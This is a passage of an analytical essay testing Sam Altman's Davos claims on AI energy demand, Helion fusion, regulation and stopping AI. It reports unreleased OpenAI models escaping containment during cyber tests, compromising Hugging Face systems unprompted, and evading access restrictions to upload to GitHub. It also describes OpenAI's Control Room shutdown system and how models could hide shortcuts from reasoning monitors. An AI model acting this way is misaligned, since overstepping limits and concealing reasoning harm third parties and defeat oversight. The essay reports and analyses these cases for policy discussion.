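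Stargate Frontier, another OpenAI campus near Abilene, will run entirely on gas, and Cleanview describes it as off the grid. In November 2026 Texas let the power company VoltaGrid install 620 gas engines there, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way*. Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas. In April the IEA had expected such plants to provide 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, so the Texas permits alone are already near the top of that range. Developers may not use all of these permits, though. When the IEA checked satellite images of on-site gas projects across the country, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

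Other companies have used a wider mix of energy sources. Google is pairing a data centre in the Texas Panhandle with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*). Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also signed deals for nuclear power, including Microsoft's agreement to buy electricity from the Three Mile Island plant.

This evidence goes against the stronger reading of Altman's claim. The capacity of AI-focused data centres more than tripled in the 18 months before the IEA's April update, and OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra without an energy breakthrough. If by "there" Altman meant models like today's, he was wrong. He could still be right about AI on a much larger scale.

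The weaker reading of Altman's claim holds up better. He predicted that AI's demand for energy would force investment into sources that do not burn carbon. That demand has drawn money into nuclear power and fusion, but much of the new supply in Texas burns gas. A handful of the projects planned there would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026). The IEA expects emissions from all the world's data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

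Developers chose gas largely because they could get it sooner than a grid connection, so the rush to gas doesn't prove that clean growth needs a breakthrough. They could have built more slowly with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants. They still lack clean power that is available around the clock and can be installed within a year or two. Radically cheaper storage, which was on Altman's list, would help, but fusion would help only if it arrived soon.

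### Helion

Altman had already invested in fusion when he spoke in Davos. In 2021 he put $375 million of his own money into Helion, a Washington state company he had chaired since 2015. Most fusion companies plan to use the heat from fusion to drive a steam turbine, but Helion plans to generate electricity directly. Its machine fires two clouds of plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, into each other and squeezes them with magnets. Fusion heats the plasma, which pushes back against the magnetic field, and the change in the field drives an electric current through the surrounding coils.

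In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant, which was to supply at least 50 MW starting in 2028. Helion is building the plant, called Orion, near Microsoft's data centres in Malaga, Washington. Some reports of Altman's Davos remarks wrongly said that Microsoft owned Helion.

In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris, its prototype, had heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius. Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, gives about 100 million degrees as the usual minimum for commercial fusion. But the plasma must also be dense enough and last long enough to release more energy than the machine puts in. The February result did not show that Polaris could do this or produce any usable electricity.

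Helion has since lowered its targets. It originally expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, or more than the machine consumes, as early as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be far less than the machine uses. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, also reports that on its website Helion now promises only "initial operations" at Orion in 2028. A Helion executive said the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW that year, and would not do so before 2029 or 2030. The Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether it must be supplying electricity by then.

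Two physicists have questioned whether the design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to offset its losses. Karl Lackner challenged Helion's assumption that the ions in its fuel, which do the fusing, can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The difference matters because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that its machine finishes each pulse before the ions cool. Helion has not published a demonstration of net electricity, which would largely settle the dispute.

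### The talks with OpenAI

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion. OpenAI would initially get 12.5% of Helion's output, and the talks centred on 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. Altman left Helion's board and recused himself from the discussions.

Helion would need 100 reactors of 50 MW each to supply OpenAI with 5 GW. If that is 12.5% of Helion's output, the total is 40 GW, or 800 reactors. If Orion starts on time at the end of 2028, Helion would have two years to finish the other 799, which is more than one a day. Larger reactors would reduce the number needed, but Helion has not yet shown that a small one works. The 2030 figure is therefore not a realistic estimate of how much fusion power OpenAI will have.

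The 2035 figure, 50 GW, is more useful for judging demand. Running constantly, that capacity would produce about 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. If OpenAI needs that much by then, Altman's premise about demand will look much stronger. But the figure comes from a negotiation, and a buyer can ask for an option on far more power than it ends up using.

OpenAI and Helion do not appear to have announced a contract since. In March, Helion would not confirm the talks and said it had no new customers to announce beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI, Helion Discuss Multi-Gigawatt Fusion Power Supply*. In June, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) still described the two companies as starting to explore working together.

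### Altman's financial interest

*USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Altman owns about a third of Helion's shares. At the June valuation, that stake is worth roughly $5 billion on paper. When he said in Davos that he wished the world would embrace fission, he was also chairman of Oklo, which was developing small fission reactors. He had invested heavily in energy, one of the two currencies he thought would matter most, and ran a company that depended on the other.

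He therefore stood to gain if investors and governments believed that AI needed new kinds of nuclear power. The US government now plans to invest $175 million in Helion, though *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026) describes the award as potential. Altman has recused himself from the talks between Helion and OpenAI, but OpenAI's negotiators still work for him, and he would benefit if they agreed to a generous price.

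This is a good reason to scrutinise his argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. He had backed Helion since 2015, years before ChatGPT, so he may well have invested because he believed the world would need fusion. Anyone can check his claim about existing energy sources against public figures. Outsiders have to rely more on his word for his forecast of demand, because much of it depends on OpenAI's own plans.

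## Who should set the rules for AI, and whether it can be stopped

OpenAI's decisions about what to train and when to release it also affect how much risk other people run. Altman said on the Davos panel that he had "a lot of empathy" for those who look at companies like his and ask, "why is our future in their hands?"

Altman said that the benefits are large enough for companies to go ahead, but that they have to find a way to get society's input. He wanted input on the values of AI systems, how safe they need to be, and how countries can coordinate so that AI in one does not badly harm another. Meanwhile, OpenAI would rely on iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that people get used to them and institutions have time "to figure out how to regulate it".

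### Few specific rules

On the panel, Altman did not propose a law, a regulator or a safety threshold. He came closest in his conversation with The Economist, where he said regulators would have to weigh AI's risks against its capabilities, as with aeroplanes, which bring enormous benefits but occasionally crash. He thought halting progress would be a mistake because of AI's "tremendous upside".

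The comparison with aeroplanes supports stricter rules than Altman asked for. An airliner can't carry passengers until a public authority has certified it, but no American law required anything similar for AI models. Engineers also understand aeroplanes much better than AI models. OpenAI admitted in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that safety arguments for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

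Altman had made more specific proposals before Davos. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license large AI platforms and hold them to certain standards, according to GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress*. In a podcast with Bill Gates shortly before the meeting, he favoured a "global regulatory body" for systems far more powerful than GPT-4. Nover's *AI takes center stage at Davos* reports that Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

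Makanju gave more detail in a World Economic Forum podcast interview in Davos. She said countries that joined would put guardrails on models to prevent specific catastrophic harms, and in return they might get computing power or models tailored to their needs. She was encouraged that rival powers had agreed on nuclear inspections during the Cold War. She said, "I don't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate," but admitted that discussions about a global agreement were not very advanced.

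Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the same podcast that he doubted the world needed an international regulator. He thought AI was too general to regulate as one thing and preferred rules for each use, such as having a doctor review AI output before it affects a patient. This is a good argument against one regulator for everything, but OpenAI's proposal covered only catastrophic risks. A harder problem for the proposal is that nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, while Makanju said OpenAI was still doing research to specify AI's catastrophic risks.

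On the panel, Hunt argued for a "light touch", because strict rules so early could "kill the golden goose before it has a chance to grow". He hoped AI could shorten the wait for a pandemic vaccine from a year to a month and make public services more productive, which would allow lower taxes. He still wanted some guardrails, because he worried that a rogue actor might use AI to build nuclear weapons. He also wanted to talk to China about common standards.

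Hunt's main reason for restraint was humility, since nobody knew where the technology was leading. But that uncertainty is also a reason for caution if some mistakes can't be undone. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, by contrast, wanted AI companies to work with regulators from the start. He drew that lesson from social media, whose record over the previous decade he called "pretty bad".

### Who chooses a system's values

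Zakaria asked whether engineers could write a kind of constitution for an AI system. Altman said GPT-4 was already much better than GPT-3 at following a set of values. He thought it was harder to settle who decides what those values are, what users may do by default and how this differs between countries.

Altman had told Axios the day before that future products would allow "quite a lot of individual customization", so users with different values would get different answers. He expected this to make many people uncomfortable, and said a toolmaker has to accept some uses it dislikes. But he said there would be limits, and that if a country said all gay people should be killed on sight, that would be "well out of bounds".

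With customisation, OpenAI has fewer questions about values to settle, but somebody still has to set the limits. Altman's example is easy because nearly all his listeners would agree with him. Setting limits is harder when large groups of people disagree about whether a view is harmful. Customisation also doesn't protect third parties, because a person whom a user wants to deceive has no say over that user's settings.

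In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that the public should set the limits democratically and that users should have "a lot of control" within them, The Decoder reported. In Davos Altman repeated that society should have a say, but he didn't explain how companies would collect its views or whether they would have to follow them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wanted broad freedom for users, with caution where the risks are uncertain and looser limits once the evidence supports them, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question*, though OpenAI would still judge the evidence.

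### Harm before release

Critics of iterative deployment object that it lets the company decide when a model is ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The people a release might harm have no vote. Iterative deployment also does little about harm before release.

Altman replied that developers need feedback. On the panel he said "the only way" to manage the risks was to put AI in people's hands and let society and the technology "coevolve", with "a very tight feedback loop and course correction". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for this approach on the grounds that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so developers have to test systems in the real world. Altman had allowed for an exception in "Planning for AGI and Beyond",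 writing that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

User feedback works well for harms that people can see and reverse. If ChatGPT invents a fact, users can complain and OpenAI can train the next model to do better. But users can't report problems with a model they don't have yet, and in July 2026 it emerged that unreleased OpenAI models had done damage outside the company.

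OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. OpenAI also described another internal case, in which a model got around restrictions on outside access to upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at that point, so experience with them gave little warning of this behavior.

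On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some AI development for two weeks. This was its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face incident and its finding that Astra, which had played no part in that attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required a pause at that level.

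OpenAI has also isolated its unreleased models more strictly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company keeps models in contained environments during research. It now trains its most advanced models, called frontier models, without an internet connection. Monitors automatically stop the job if they detect that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

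These events partly support Altman, because OpenAI found problems and changed course. But it learned from models that the public did not have, and Hugging Face suffered from a test it had not agreed to. Altman largely accepted the objection in September. According to The Next Web, he wrote that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and had not covered what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

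OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, and it describes fully rigorous ones as an "aspirational north star". In November it began letting outside evaluators work inside the company, including METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the evaluators will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. This should make OpenAI's claims easier to check, but the evaluators don't decide whether a training run goes ahead.

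### The red button

Near the end of the conversation with *The Economist*, Minton Beddoes asked Altman whether he would pull the plug if he sensed danger. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'*, he said there was no "big magic red button" that would blow up the data centre, though most people assume there is one. He thought safety lay in "the many little decisions along the way", and cited GPT-4, whose launch OpenAI had delayed by seven or eight months.

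In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built something close to a red button. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

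The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research but not yet all its other research. The company has separate ways of shutting down its public services.

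Altman's remark is out of date if he meant that OpenAI couldn't quickly stop a dangerous model in its own data centres. His broader point holds up better. A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had already got past controls designed to contain them. Control Room also can't undo what a model has done or stop a copy running on someone else's computers. Its usefulness depends on decisions such as what to monitor and how serious a problem must be before the system stops a job.

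One company's button can't stop AI progress altogether, because it has no effect on competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies preferred the word "pacing". OpenAI's August pause is therefore compatible with Altman's view that halting progress would be a mistake, though it shows that a leading company can suspend part of its development work over safety. The pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI much, since Astra came out about two weeks after the announcement.

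### Judging an AI by its explanations

On the panel, Altman made two technical claims that later evidence can test. The first was that existing alignment techniques would not "scale all the way to much more powerful systems", so researchers would have to invent new ones. This has held up so far. In August 2026 he told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If he was right, it is safe to keep releasing stronger models only if researchers invent the new techniques in time.

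He made the second remark when Zakaria asked whether people would have to trust AI as a black box. Altman said he couldn't understand Zakaria by examining the 100 trillion synapses in his brain, but could ask him to "explain to me your reasoning" and decide whether the steps sounded reasonable. He thought people would judge AI systems the same way, and he expected researchers to be able to "X-ray the brain of an AI" better than a person's.

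This works for conclusions that people can check. A valid mathematical proof is valid even if the model reached the answer by different steps. But someone who wants to know why a model took an action, or whether it will behave well later, needs a true account of what drove it, and a reasonable-sounding explanation might not be one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

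Training could make this problem worse. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Someone reading only its reasoning would then think its behaviour had improved.

Written reasoning can still be useful, because a monitor may catch a model that openly describes what it is about to do. But Altman's test was whether the steps sound reasonable, and a model could learn to pass it by leaving out any steps that sound unreasonable.

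### Altman's changing position on regulation

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, Goldman (2025) contrasted this with the licensing agency Altman had proposed two years earlier, and noted that Altman had said almost nothing about AI safety.

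By the summer of 2026 Altman was asking for more oversight again. In July he proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and share AI with countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum resembles the exchange that Makanju had described in Davos, with the United States in charge.

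Shortly before Astra's release, Altman confirmed that the US government had reviewed it under a voluntary scheme. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he also said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. He attributed its inaction to the difficulty of regulating a fast-moving technology without slowing innovation, though his own testimony in 2025 had given Congress little reason to hurry.

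On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules". He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including some it had not previously endorsed, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its position.

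Days later Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one before acting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for that either, and offered to slow down without Congress. Sixteen months earlier, he had asked Congress not to slow the industry down.

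Some critics suspect that large AI companies support regulation because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply. Lehane proposed applying the safety rules only to the few well-funded companies building the most capable systems, and Makanju had made much the same argument in Davos. If lawmakers did this, the rules would burden OpenAI more than a start-up, at least until the start-up was building comparable systems.

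Altman goes further in his latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he published with Brockman on 30 November. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and AI companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This weakens Altman's earlier hope of judging AI by its explanations, because people can't tell whether an argument is reasonable if they can't follow it.

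Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. But they consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so Altman still thinks halting progress would be a mistake. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes (2026) commented on the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism would be too harsh if someone independent decided when to raise the limits, but Altman and Brockman want the AI companies to agree on them among themselves.
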